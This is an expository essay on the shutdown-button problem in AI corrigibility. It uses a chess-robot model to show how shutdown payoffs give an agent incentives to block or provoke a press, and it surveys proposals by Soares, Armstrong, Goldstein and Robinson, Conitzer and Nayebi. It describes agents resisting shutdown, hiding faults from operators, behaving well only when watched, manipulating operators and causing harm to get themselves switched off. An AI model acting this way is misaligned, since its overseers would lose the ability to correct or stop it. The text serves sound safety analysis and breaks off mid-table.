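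The threshold for pressing is much closer to WORK's value of 100 than the threshold for blocking is, although both actions lose two games. This is because the lost games count only if nobody presses the button. After BLOCK, there is a 95% chance of that, so the expected loss is 1.9 games. After PRESS, the chance is only 20%, so the expected loss is 0.4 games.

At c = 150 the discount is so large that the robot would give up every game of the day for an 80% chance of a press, scoring 0.8 × 150 = 120 against 110 for WORK. Making shutdown very rewarding does remove the agent's reason to block it, but once the payoff is high enough, any action that makes a press more likely beats ordinary work, whatever the action sacrifices.

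### Which actions the theorems cover

Neither proof depends on anything specific to shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino. A gambler has a 50% chance of winning $100 and otherwise gets $10, for an average of $55. The casino offers to cut the large prize to $90 and raise the chance of winning it to 75%. This raises the average to $70, so the gambler accepts the smaller prize for a better chance of winning it. BLOCK is the same trade, with work as the large prize and shutdown as the small one.

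For PRESS, shutdown is the large prize. Another of the guide's gambles pays $1,000 with a 60% chance and $10 otherwise, for an average of $604. Cutting the $10 to $5 while increasing the chance of $1,000 to 70% raises the average to $701.50. The robot makes the same trade when it plays worse chess to make a press more likely.

The casino argument also strengthens the result in one respect, because it starts from the payoffs and finds an action, while the two theorems start from a particular action and find a payoff that makes it attractive. Whenever the two prizes differ and the chance of the larger one is below 100%, a maximizer would accept some conceivable trade. With a payoff of 95, for example, the chess robot would choose WORK from its three actions, but it might still jam the button if it could do so with a smaller sacrifice. Whether such a trade is available depends on what the agent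 can do, and more capable agents have more options.

The theorems also cover harmless actions, such as the extra care over a subagent that happens to reassure the programmers. Some actions that make a press more likely are harmless too. Suppose the robot spends part of its morning writing an honest report on a fault in its own software. It loses two games and makes a press more likely, so the report has the same numbers as PRESS. Operators would be glad to have that report. A robot with a high enough payoff would write it, but would be just as ready to invent a fault if that worked equally well.

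Some manipulation, however, gives up no work value, so the theorems don't apply to it, though the formula for the score still does. If the robot could use an idle minute to talk the operators out of pressing the button, it would still win 100 games, and the chance of a press might fall to 5%. At c = 0, this manipulation would score 95, compared with 80 for WORK. It would beat WORK at any payoff below 100, including payoffs at which BLOCK does not.

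### What blocking could look like

The programmers expect to press the button when they discover that something is wrong with U_N. An agent with a low shutdown payoff could therefore make a press less likely, with little effort, by hiding the problem from them. It might leave an error out of its reports, or behave especially well while people are watching. Physically guarding the button is probably a poor strategy for an agent that people can still overpower, since it would alarm them.

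The same agent might switch from blocking the button press to seeking it if its circumstances changed. Arbital describes a plain-switch agent that sees an asteroid approaching Earth, with a 99% chance of impact. The impact is terrible according to the normal function but less so according to the shutdown function, which doesn't count the damage. The agent expects a higher score if the shutdown function applies, so it tries to get its button pressed. Its operators would then lose its help when they most needed it, even though neither utility function had changed.

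### Provoked shutdown

An agent with a high shutdown payoff and its own access to the button is useless but fairly harmless. At c = 150, a chess robot that could press its own button would do so at once and score 150, more than any action in the table. The same agent is more dangerous if it can't reach the button. The button exists to let people respond to bad behaviour, so the agent could get it pressed by behaving badly. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might intentionally cause harm to convince its programmers to shut it down.

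Programmers would surely give harm a low score in U_N, but the plain switch weakens that restraint most for the worst acts. U_N counts only if nobody presses the button, and the worse the act, the more likely the operators are to press it. Suppose an act is so alarming that the operators press in 99% of cases, and U_N scores the day at −400 if they don't. At c = 150, the act has an expected utility of 0.01 × (−400) + 0.99 × 150 = 144.5, which is well above that of WORK and also above that of the milder PRESS. A shutdown function that took account of the first action could score such a history lower after the press, but the simple one gives the robot the full 150.

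Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson defend agents of this general kind in *Shutdown-seeking AI*. Their systems have shutdown as their only final goal, and people put barriers in the way so that the easiest route to shutdown is to do useful work. Goldstein and Robinson accept that a system might try to annoy or frighten people into shutting it down, for example by producing disturbing pictures of animals when it is supposed to make cute ones. They reply that operators can treat this as a safe failure and try again with a better set-up, in which misbehaving achieves less than working does. For example, operators could respond to misbehaviour with a "slow shutdown", cutting the system's computing power until it can barely run but not quite switching it off.

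In terms of the plain switch, a slow shutdown lowers the payoff for a press that the agent has provoked. This would deter the robot if the operators could tell a provoked press from an ordinary one, as they probably could with disturbing pictures. The proposal is weaker against an agent that can disguise its provocation, and it does not help if people can't recover from the first harmful act. Goldstein and Robinson are open to the possibility that no adequate set-up exists for a superintelligent system, though they doubt that anyone could easily show this.

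*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers a similar system whose main goal is to be off and whose secondary goal is to be helpful. Conitzer worries about what such a system might do before it shuts down. It could blow up the world, which would certainly turn it off. It could create other powerful AI systems to make sure that its shutdown had worked. Or it could delay shutting down while it made large changes to the world so that its plan would not fail.

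The plain switch reduces the first of these worries, since an agent that destroys itself without a press never receives c_high, but it does nothing about the delay. The chess robot would gain almost ten points at c = 150 by raising the chance of a press from 80% to 99% without losing any more games, so elaborate preparations may be worthwhile.

To deal with these problems, Conitzer proposes two barriers, one inside the other, with the shutdown button between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak. Any ability that would worry people should make this barrier easy to get through, so that a system with that ability uses it to reach the button. If people fear manipulation, for example, solving puzzles about what other people think could open the inner barrier, provided the puzzles are easier than manipulating an actual person. The system would then have no need to frighten anyone. Conitzer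 acknowledges that designers may misjudge which abilities are dangerous, or set the barrier too high. Operators whose system keeps switching itself off will also be tempted to strengthen the barrier and carry on.

### An agent that objects to tampering

The theorems assume an expected utility maximizer with a particular U, but Thornley's later result doesn't assume a utility function. As Thorstad summarizes it, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Under six conditions on its preferences and planning, an agent that prefers some prospect without a press to some prospect with one reliably chooses to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference reliably chooses to cause one. One condition is that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

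Thorstad questions that condition with the example of his dog. The dog wants to eat something he has found on a walk, but once Thorstad asks him to drop it, he would rather drop it. An agent that cares about people's wishes might likewise prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. A request may also change what the agent believes, because people who ask for a shutdown have probably noticed a danger.

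The plain-switch agent gets no such information from a press, because the model contains no uncertainty about whether U_N is right. The programmers could still give it an aversion to tampering by writing a penalty into U_N. If jamming the button counted as a loss of 10 extra games, the threshold for BLOCK would fall from 87.33 to 24, so a robot with c = 0 would still jam it. With a loss of 30 extra games, it would not. Any such penalty lowers the threshold by only a finite amount, which is why, as Soares and colleagues note, an agent with a sufficiently low payoff could resist even if U_N penalized resistance.

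Such a penalty protects people less against being provoked into pressing the button than against being blocked from pressing it. A robot that expects its provocation to succeed also expects U_N not to apply, so it gives little weight to any penalty in U_N.

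## Choosing a fixed payoff for shutting down

A low payoff makes the robot jam the button and a high one makes it provoke a press, so the programmers could try a payoff in between. This might satisfy both the second and third requirements, which rule out incentives to prevent or cause a press. By Theorems 1 and 2, WORK is the chess robot's best action for any c between 87.33 and 100.67. At c = 95, WORK scores 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 95 = 99, BLOCK scores 97.85 and PRESS scores 95.6, so the robot plays chess and neither blocks nor provokes a press.

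### How the safe range closes

The range is 13 games wide only because interfering with the button loses the robot two games. Suppose it finds quicker methods that lose only 0.1 games. The blocking threshold rises to 99.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.15 = 99.37, and the pressing threshold falls to 99.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 100.03. The table shows the safe range for different losses:

| Games lost by BLOCK or PRESS | Lowest safe c | Highest safe c |
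|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.33 | 100.67 |
| 1 | 93.67 | 100.33 |
| 0.1 | 99.37 | 100.03 |
| 0.01 | 99.937 | 100.003 |

In the limit, where interference loses no games at all, only c = 100 is left.

Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that a payoff near the ideal one may be good enough while manipulation is hard, but that it has to get closer as manipulation gets easier. A payoff of 95 could therefore work in every test on a robot that is bad at manipulation and fail on a more capable one with the same utility function.

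Operators can also widen the range of safe payoffs by making interference harder. If a locked room and suspicious staff meant that BLOCK and PRESS each lost the robot 20 games, any c from −26.67 to 106.67 would be safe. Most of the widening is at the low end, because the games lost by choosing PRESS rarely count. Locks would help as long as the robot couldn't find an easy way around them.

### A payoff equal to the best work

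Soares and colleagues choose the one payoff that remains in the limit:

c_high = max over a1 and a2 of U_N(a1, ¬Pr, a2).

c_high is the most U_N that the agent can get if nobody presses the button. The chess robot can win at most 100 games, so its c_high is 100.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* explains the effect with another casino game. An attendant puts $100 in a red box and $100 in a blue box, and a coin toss decides which one the gambler gets. The attendant then offers to raise the chance of the red box from 50% to 75% in return for cutting the blue box to $90. The gambler should refuse, because the average payout would fall from $100 to $97.50. When both boxes hold the same amount, the gambler gains nothing from a better chance of getting one of them.

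The same holds for any set of first actions. With c standing for the payoff in the equation, the plain switch's expected utility can be rewritten as

EU(a1) = c − p(¬Pr; a1) · (c − v_N(a1)).

No work value is larger than c, so the amount subtracted is never negative and no action scores more than c. The best work scores exactly c, however likely a press is. Any other action falls short of c by the work value it gives up, multiplied by the chance that nobody presses. BLOCK falls short by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 games and PRESS by 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. At this payoff, then, the agent has no reason to give up any work value to influence the button.

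When the result of the work is uncertain, the fixed payoff c has to equal the payoff the agent expects from its best plan, which may be less than the payoff for the best possible result. The shutdown payoff for Yudkowsky's cauldron robot was too high because it matched the payoff for a full cauldron.

### The tie with a certain press

The formula also reveals a weakness. An action falls short of c only if there is some chance that nobody presses. An action that makes a press certain therefore scores exactly 100, the same as a full day of chess, whatever it does to the robot's games or to anything else that U_N measures. The robot has no reason to choose such an action over a full day of chess, and no reason to avoid it.

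An action that makes a press almost certain comes close to the same score. The alarming act from the previous section has a 99% chance of a press and a U_N score of −400 otherwise. At c = 100 it falls short by 0.01 × 500 = 5 games, so the robot avoids it. If the operators were 99.99% likely to press, it would fall short by only 0.05 games. A robot that estimated scores only to the nearest tenth of a game couldn't reliably tell this act from a good day's work.

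A reader of *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, an online post about Armstrong's 2010 proposal, raised a similar worry, asking whether an AI system that valued taking control and being blown up equally would just blow itself up, since that was much easier. A reply pointed out that the system has no notion of effort apart from what its utility function counts. This answers part of the worry. A plan's difficulty already lowers its expected utility, so a payoff that matches the expected utility takes the difficulty into account. But the two options are still tied, so the agent's choice depends on how its program breaks ties.

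Another reader expected an agent to be lazy because acting takes effort, so it wouldn't interfere without a reason. In the plain switch, any penalty for effort would have to be part of U_N, which doesn't apply after a press. A lazy robot would therefore still be indifferent between its best day's work and an elaborate scheme that was certain to get the button pressed.

Lowering the payoff slightly would break the tie, but it would also give the robot an incentive to prevent a press. At c = 99, a guaranteed press scores 99 and WORK scores 99.8, so the robot prefers to work. But at any payoff below 100, persuading the operators not to press during an idle minute, which loses no games, scores higher than WORK. A designer could instead keep c at 100 and require the robot to settle ties in favour of the higher work value. That would handle exact ties, but not near ties that the robot misjudges.

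### Setbacks and windfalls

Even a perfectly chosen constant is right only for the situation it was chosen for. Suppose the programmers set c to 100 in the evening, and by the next morning the robot's prospects have changed. Overheating might have slowed it down, so that WORK would now win 60 games and the other two actions 58 each. Or many more opponents might have turned up, so that the three actions would win 150, 148 and 148. If the chances of a press stay the same, the scores are:

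| First action | As planned | After a setback | After a windfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 100 | 68 | 140 |
| BLOCK | 98.1 | 60.1 | 145.6 |
| PRESS | 99.6 | 91.6 | 109.6 |

The robot gets its button pressed after the setback and jams the button after the windfall. Soares and colleagues describe the same two cases. An agent that starts indifferent to its button and then wins the lottery expects much more utility from continuing to run, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown. An agent that loses expected utility has a reason to get the button pressed to avoid the loss.

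A modest change in the robot's prospects can make it interfere with the button. With c at 100 and interference losing two games, WORK is the robot's best action only while its work value stays between 99.33 and 112.67. If the robot expects to win 99 games instead of 100, PRESS scores 99.4 and WORK 99.2. The programmers could protect against setbacks by choosing a lower payoff, but this would move the safe range down without widening it. At c = 90, the robot would keep working until its work value fell below 89.33, but it would start jamming the button once that value rose above 102.67.

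Making interference harder is not enough to deter the robot after a large setback. Even if PRESS took the whole day and the robot won none of the 60 games, PRESS would score 0.8 × 100 = 80, compared with 68 for WORK.

These changes of incentive also come at bad times for the operators. If the robot found a loophole, such as winning by forfeit by frightening its opponents away, it might expect 150 wins. It would then have a reason to jam the button just when the operators urgently wanted to press it. If the operators instead banned one of the robot's tricks to improve its behaviour, and the work values fell to 90, 88 and 88, PRESS would score 97.6 and WORK 92, so the robot would respond to a modest correction by trying to get itself shut down.

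New information can make a fixed payoff too high or too low even if nothing else changes. In another game from *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a coin lies under a cloth. The blue box contains $100 if the coin shows heads and nothing if it shows tails. The gambler gets the blue box unless somebody presses a button within five minutes, in which case they get the red box. The attendant correctly works out that the blue box is worth $50 on average and puts $50 in the red one. When he then lifts the cloth, the gambler wants the button pressed if the coin shows tails and left alone if it shows heads, although the contents of the boxes have not changed.

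The system can also get news about the value of shutdown instead of the value of work. A comment on *AI indifference through utility manipulation* describes an AI system that may have a backup copy. Survival is worth 2 to the system with or without a backup, but destruction is worth 2 with a backup and 0 without one. If the two cases are equally likely, destruction is worth 1 on average, so adding 1 to its value in both cases makes it equal to survival. Destruction is then worth 3 with a backup and 1 without one. If the system later learns that it has no backup, it prefers survival (2 to 1), and if it learns that it has one, it prefers destruction (3 to 2).

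### The rescaling suggestion

MIRI's *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility* gives much the same account in a dialogue between the researchers and people who think the problem is easy. A computer scientist first proposes the plain switch and is told that it gives the AI system a reason to interfere with the button. Since rescaling a utility function doesn't change the preferences it represents, the scientist then suggests scaling the two functions so that the system expects the same utility from each. The reply is that this "can work for a single moment, but not much longer", because the system's options change, and as soon as it has a setback, it will want the button pressed for the sake of the shutdown utility.

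MIRI's communications team assembled the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which include the dialogue. MIRI (2025) announced the book's release on its blog in September. On 30 September, Raemon (2025) reposted the dialogue on the forum LessWrong in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. Raemon had worked on the book's website and wanted to give people who doubted MIRI's confidence a fuller version of the argument to respond to.

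The exchange came more than ten years after the 2015 paper, which already contains both the suggestion and the reply. Choosing c_high is one way to rescale U_S, and Soares and colleagues raise the lottery objection soon after giving their formula for it. The phrase "a single moment" is slightly too strong for a weak agent, since the chess robot would tolerate any work value from 99.33 to 112.67. It is about right for an agent that can influence its operators with almost no loss. If interfering lost the robot only 0.1 games, the range would be 99.97 to 100.63.

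### Why the programmers can't work out the constant beforehand

To calculate the payoff in advance, the programmers would need to know the value of the agent's best plan. Soares and colleagues note that this value may not be known when the agent is built. According to Arbital, this is because people can't foresee the best policies an advanced agent will find. The programmers may know U_N exactly and still not know how high a score is possible, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing how many games a strong player will win.

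The programmers' ideas about how to do the task are a poor guide to the best possible score. Soares and colleagues mention a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. An estimate of the best score that considered only ordinary oscillators would have missed this solution.

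An underestimate would give the chess robot a reason to block. Suppose the programmers set c to 100 because that is the most games they can imagine the robot winning, but it finds a way to win 130, or 128 if it also interferes with the button. WORK would then score 124 and BLOCK 126.6. More capable agents are harder to supervise, and the estimate is also less reliable for them because they are more likely to find something their programmers missed.

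A reader of *AI indifference through utility manipulation* went further, arguing that if people could calculate the utility of each result separately, they wouldn't need an AI agent, because they could feed possible actions into the calculation and pick the best one. This goes too far, since it is often much easier to estimate roughly what a plan will achieve than to make the plan. For example, the operators could run the chess robot for a month and average the results. But that average would be right only for ordinary days, and the robot's incentives would change on the others.

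In an example from Armstrong's 2010 technical report, someone sits in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI system at the first sign that it is turning against people. The easiest way to stop the system from going after the detonator would be to give being blown up exactly the same utility as a successful defection. But people would need to know the exact utility of defection, and if they knew it, they would rather set it to zero or minus infinity. The technique is useful only when the system's utility is too complicated for people to follow, and then they can't work out the right payoff by hand. Armstrong adds that the system would be much better than people at sorting possible worlds in the way his own method requires, but that giving it the job is potentially dangerous, especially while it is improving itself.

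### Letting people set the payoff at the moment of the press

The programmers could instead let the operators choose the payoff after pressing the button. By noon the operators know about the slow morning or the extra opponents, so the payoff would be up to date, but the robot could influence it.

Suppose the operators want c to match the work value and ask the robot how many games it would have won if they had left it running. The true answer is 100. If the robot says 101 and they believe it, PRESS scores 0.2 × 98 + 0.8 × 101 = 100.4 and WORK scores 100.2, so exaggerating by one game is enough to make provoking a press worthwhile. A robot that expects the operators to believe 150 is in the same position as one with a fixed payoff of 150.

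The operators can't solve this by being suspicious. If the robot expects them to discount its answer and settle on 80, BLOCK scores 97.1 and WORK 96, so it jams the button to avoid a payoff that is too low. The operators could ignore the robot's answer and judge from its play, but then it could influence what they see, for example by saving its most impressive games for the hour before noon. In each case, the robot's choice in the morning depends on the number it expects the operators to choose.

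This is a small instance of a problem described in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). The paper considers agents that gradually learn their values from their programmers, other people or their surroundings. Such an agent's existing values may conflict with the ones it is about to learn, which gives it a motive to manipulate the process. If the operators choose the payoff when the button is pressed, they supply only one missing number in the utility function, but the robot knows beforehand that it would like that number to be high.

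## Other ways of weighting the two goals

A shutdown payoff that works for the chess robot one day can give it a reason to interfere with its button the next. So far the designer has kept the plain switch between the two utility functions and looked for the right payoff. The designer could instead change how the two functions are weighted.

### A weighted sum without the button

A common way to combine two objectives is to give each a weight and add them up:

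U(a1, o, a2) = w · U_N(a1, o, a2) + (1 − w) · U_S(a1, o, a2), with w between 0 and 1.

This looks promising because the same formula applies whether or not somebody presses the button. Under the plain switch, the robot interfered because a press replaced one score with another.

Suppose the robot chose WORK and has won 40 games by noon. It can play on and finish with 100, or shut down and finish with 40. U_S gives 100 points for shutting down and 0 for playing on. With w = 0.75, playing on scores 0.75 × 100 = 75 and shutting down scores 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 100 = 55, so the robot plays on. With w = 0.5, the scores are 50 and 70, so it shuts down. The two options score the same at w = 0.625.

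Neither calculation includes the operators' decision, so a robot with w = 0.75 plays on after a press, and a robot with w = 0.5 shuts down at noon even if nobody has touched the button. Other weights and payoffs only change which of these two things happens. The outcome can also depend on how the work is going. On a slow day, when the afternoon would bring only 20 more games, the robot with w = 0.75 scores 45 for playing on and 55 for stopping, so it would stop on slow days and play on during good ones, whether or not anyone had pressed the button.

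Benavoli and colleagues prove a general version of this. They start with the natural requirement that a robot's preferences among tasks not depend on whether it shuts down, and that its preference about shutting down not depend on the task. An emergency stop, for example, works the same way whatever the machine is making. By a standard theorem, the robot's utility must then be the sum of a shutdown part and a task part. They show that the shutdown part must depend on the human's command if the robot is to avoid both blocking shutdowns the human wants and causing shutdowns the human doesn't want.

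The designer could therefore give the chess robot 70 points for matching the command, which means stopping if the button is pressed and playing on if it isn't. After a press, stopping scores 40 + 70 = 110 and playing on scores 100, so the robot obeys. But the robot again has a reason to jam the button. WORK now has an expected utility of 0.8 × 170 + 0.2 × 110 = 158, while BLOCK has 0.95 × 168 + 0.05 × 108 = 165 if the robot has won 38 games by noon. The proof doesn't cover this problem because its robot can disobey the human's command but can't change it.

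### All the weight on shutdown

At w = 0, the agent's only goal is to shut down. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes such an agent as fairly safe but not very useful, since it will shut itself down instead of working. The barriers to shutdown in *Shutdown-seeking AI* are meant to solve this. People remove them once the system has done useful work.

Suppose the robot scores 1 if it ends the day shut down and 0 otherwise. It can't reach the button, but the operators have promised to press it after 90 wins, and the robot is 95% sure that it can win that many. If frightening the operators would get them to press the button 80% of the time, the robot plays chess. If it learns to frighten them with a 99% success rate, it does that instead. It also has no reason to win a 91st game. Because the robot plays only to get shut down, the operators get useful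 work only while that is the most likely way to achieve shutdown, and only as much as they demand.

Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. One is that developers could train such a system. They could define shutdown fairly simply, for example as the system's use of computing power falling below a threshold. During training, they could put a shutdown button in the environment and give a large reward for each press. The same goal would serve for any task, since each user could hold the shutdown command and give it in return for the work. Goldstein and Robinson think it would be considerably harder to train a system to balance its goals so exactly that it is indifferent to whether its button is pressed.

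Training could still produce the wrong goal. The system might come to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, which would give it a reason to disconnect the button and keep pressing it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a related failure. If an agent that is supposed to shut down learns to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, it may stay on to keep taking them.

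Another claimed benefit is that the agent has less reason to take endless precautions. An agent whose goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips may go on using up resources even when it is 99.999% sure of having succeeded, because it can become surer by counting again or making more. An agent that has shut down can't go on checking. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might take precautions beforehand, such as disempowering people who could prevent a second attempt at shutdown. But they argue that simply trying to shut down is more reliable, since people might stop the agent while it was taking those precautions. The argument is weaker for a temporary shutdown, since the agent might first set up defences to protect itself while it is off.

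The remaining benefit is that the shutdown button can act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Operators who worry about hacking could lock the button in a safe that opens only if someone cracks its codes. A system that learned to hack would open the safe and shut itself down, and the operators would learn that it had become dangerous. To detect internet access, they could put the shutdown instructions on a website.

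Manipulation threatens usefulness as well as safety, because a system that keeps provoking its own shutdown gets little done. Slow shutdowns are meant to deter this manipulation. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems to test the development process and then deploying systems with other goals. They admit that the deployed systems would lack the tripwire. Those systems would also have the ordinary reasons to resist shutdown, so the original problem would return in the systems people rely on.

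Conitzer would keep the shutdown goal during deployment. His system might waste time looking for a way to shut itself down, but he thinks designers can arrange things so that it soon does better by giving up and working. He also worries that people could come to depend on a system that fails to reach its shutdown button for years and then succeeds.

Conitzer sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume:

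- For every dangerous level of ability, there is a lower level that is enough to get through the inner barrier to the button.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
- That system goes straight to the button and presses it.
- Developers then stop building stronger systems.

If these assumptions all hold, nobody builds a dangerous system, because a weaker one has already shut itself down and its developers have heeded the warning. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong. Only the third concerns the agent's goal, while the others depend on people foreseeing every dangerous ability, avoiding large jumps in ability and resisting the temptation to continue after a shutdown.

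A shutdown-seeking agent fails the third of the 2015 requirements by design. It may also resist changes to its goal. Goldstein and Robinson point out that an agent whose only goal is shutdown has a reason to stop people from removing that goal.

### Penalties for tampering

A designer could instead keep the plain switch and write penalties for tampering into U_N. With a shutdown payoff of 0, the chess robot jams its button, but an extra loss of 30 games for jamming is enough to stop it. The penalty works because it names the only method of blocking in the example. Suppose the robot has two more:

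| First action | Games won if nobody presses | Penalty | Chance of a press | Score at c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play chess all morning (WORK) | 100 | 0 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Jam the button (BLOCK) | 98 | 30 | 0.05 | 64.6 |
| Leave a fault out of the noon report | 97 | 0 | 0.05 | 92.15 |
| Put on a show match to please the operators | 95 | 0 | 0.08 | 87.4 |

Jamming would score 93.1 without the penalty. The penalty leads the robot to leave the fault out of its report instead, which scores 92.15, less than one point lower. If the programmers then penalize false reports, the robot stages a show match. The programmers have to find every method that scores above 80 before the robot goes back to playing chess all morning, and it may know methods that they don't.

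The penalty discourages particular methods of interfering, but it doesn't change the difference between the work value and the shutdown payoff, which is the agent's reason to interfere. Soares and colleagues warn about an agent in this position searching for "exotic ways" of influencing the programmers.

Penalties may still be enough for an agent with few options. The objection is strongest when the agent can think of more methods than its designers can. Each new penalty then makes the designers more confident without removing the problem.

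A broader penalty could apply to any change in the chance of a press, whatever the method, compared with what the chance would have been if the robot had done nothing. If the penalty were 200 points times the change in probability, BLOCK would lose 30 points however the robot carried it out, and would no longer be worthwhile. But the robot would also lose 120 points for an honest fault report that raised the chance from 20% to 80%, because the penalty applies equally to manipulation and to telling the operators something they need to know.

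### A fixed probability in place of the real one

Under the plain switch, the agent can change the weights on U_N and U_S because those weights are the real probabilities. Arbital considers a rule that replaces them with constants, such as 0.75 and 0.25. Before a press, the agent scores each first action by

0.75 · E[U_N | O ∉ Press; a1] + 0.25 · E[U_S | O ∈ Press; a1].

It behaves as if the chance of a press were always 25%. For the chess robot, the U_N part is just 0.75 times the work value, and the U_S part is 0.25 times the shutdown payoff:

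| First action | Real chance of a press | Score at c = 0 | Score at c = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 0.2 | 75 | 112.5 |
| BLOCK | 0.05 | 73.5 | 111 |
| PRESS | 0.8 | 73.5 | 111 |

WORK scores 1.5 points higher than the next-best option at either payoff, and would at any other, because the payoff adds the same amount to every row. The programmers therefore don't have to know how many games the robot can win. After a press, the robot maximizes U_S and shuts down.

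The rule also gives the agent some reason to prepare for shutdown. In the building-site example, U_S was 10 if the machinery obeyed the button and 2 if it didn't. The fixed mixture gives that difference of 8 a weight of 0.25, so the agent would give up as much as 0.25 × 8 / 0.75 = 2.67 points of work value to write the obedient software. This amount depends on how the programmers scale U_S, so the exchange rate still matters. It doesn't depend on the actual chance that the button will be pressed. If that chance were 1%, the same preparation would be worth only about 0.08 points of work value.

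The rule fails when the agent can link the button to something else. In Arbital's example, a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning 1,000 points and is otherwise worth nothing. Simply buying the ticket adds 0.75 × 0.001 = 0.00075 to the agent's score. But the agent could arrange for someone or something to press the button if, and only if, the ticket loses. The ticket has then won in every case without a press, so it adds 0.75 × 1,000 = 750. The agent acts as if this arrangement gave the ticket a 75% chance of winning, although the chance is still one in a million and the agent will almost certainly be shut down.

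In the asteroid example, the asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, and U_N gives 100 points if it misses and 0 if it hits. Suppose U_S gives the same score either way, so we can leave it out. If the agent does nothing, the U_N part is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. A mission that cut the chance of impact to 50% would raise it to 37.5. Arranging for the button to be pressed if the asteroid hits would raise it to 75. The agent would then have no reason to deflect the asteroid, because the asteroid already misses in every case without a press.

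The plain-switch agent wanted its button pressed so that U_S would apply. The agent with a fixed mixture has a different reason. It can't change how much U_S counts, so it moves the bad outcomes into the cases where U_N doesn't apply.

The chess robot could do the same with its afternoon opponent, who is equally likely to be weak (100 wins) or strong (60). Getting the button pressed whenever the opponent is strong raises the robot's work value from 80 to 100. The robot would give up nearly 20 games to arrange this, and it would then be shut down on at least half of all days. It would also have a reason to stop the operators from pressing the button when the opponent is weak. The rule therefore fails both the second and third requirements. Soares and colleagues used a coin toss to show the same weakness in their own design.

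Arbital describes a repair by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. In the simplified version, the agent still treats the probability of a button press as fixed while it compares actions, but that probability must be accurate. The agent looks for an action that is best if the probability is q and that actually leads to a press with probability q.

Sometimes no such action exists. Suppose that in the asteroid example U_S also gives 10 points for a miss. If the agent assumes a 10% chance of a press, its best plan is to have the button pressed exactly when the asteroid hits, but that makes the real chance 99%. If it assumes 99%, U_S has nearly all the weight, and the best plan is to have the button pressed exactly when the asteroid misses. That makes the real chance 1%, and an agent that assumes 1% goes back to the original plan.

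In Olah and Taylor's full proposal, the agent considers what would happen if something outside the situation set the button. A press would then carry no information about the asteroid, so the agent would gain nothing by linking the two. Arbital reports a suspicion that this agent might misbehave too, because it ignores real connections between the button and the rest of the world and so may assign a very low probability to the world it is actually in.

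### Ranking obedience above work

Under all of these rules, enough work can outweigh the agent's reason to leave the button alone. A designer could prevent this by ranking the goals. Benavoli and colleagues arrive at ranking by considering the bonus for obedience, which has to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would outweigh any number of tasks, but infinity plus 60 games equals infinity plus 100, so the robot could no longer choose between better and worse work.

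A lexicographic ranking replaces the single number with a pair. The first entry is 1 if the robot did as the human commanded and 0 if it didn't, and the second is its score for the task. The robot compares first entries and uses the second only to break ties. After the human presses the shutdown button, (1, 40 games) beats (0, 1,000,000 games), and (1, 40 games) beats (1, 30 games). The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, letter by letter.

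Strict rankings become awkward when the agent is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot with "do not kill" as its top priority might refuse to drive out for coffee, because driving always carries some risk of killing someone. They think a shutdown command largely avoids this problem because it is clear and people can prepare for its consequences. That seems right for a robot that only has to decide whether to obey. But if the robot can also act in advance to make its obedience more likely, it would give up all its games to raise the probability of obeying by one in a billion.

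### Nayebi's case against a single reward

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses a ranking with finite weights. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, begins with a result meant to show that some separation of goals is necessary. It concerns an agent that receives a reward at each step and maximizes the total, counting each later step for less than the one before. The agent's environment has three special features:

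- An action, OFF, shuts the agent down and brings zero reward from then on.
- Another action, REWIRE, replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward.
- Some states are catastrophic for people but still give the agent a positive reward.

Nayebi concludes that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of this kind. Suppose that genuine rewards never exceed 1 per step and that each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Working forever is then worth at most 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Shutting down is worth 0, so the agent resists it whenever it expects to gain by continuing. If REWIRE brings 2.1 per step, it is worth 21, and the agent prefers it to honest work. Nayebi also adds a valuable resource that the agent can reach only by passing through a catastrophic state, so the best plan goes through that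 state.

The conclusion depends heavily on these features. OFF is assumed to be worth nothing, like a shutdown payoff of 0. REWIRE is attractive only to an agent that values whatever reward it later receives. The chess robot in the 2015 model scores outcomes with its present utility function, so changing a counter to show 200 wins would gain it nothing. Nayebi's result is therefore a warning about agents that maximize a reward signal, but it doesn't show that every possible U must fail.

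*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives another reason to read it narrowly. The paper presents a method for modifying any goal to meet the first, second, third and fifth requirements, with an extension for the fourth.

### Five scores with gaps between the weights

Nayebi's own design is for an assistant that has a possible action in mind. It can act at once, which disables the off-switch, or it can switch itself off, or it can wait for a person to approve the action or turn it off. It can also send the person a message. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores, shown here with invented weights for a chess robot whose task score runs from −100 to 100:

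| Score | How it works | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | 1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching itself off | −1 or 1 | α1 = 3,500 |
| Switch access | A penalty for changing the chance that the off-switch works | −1 to 0 | α2 = 2,300 |
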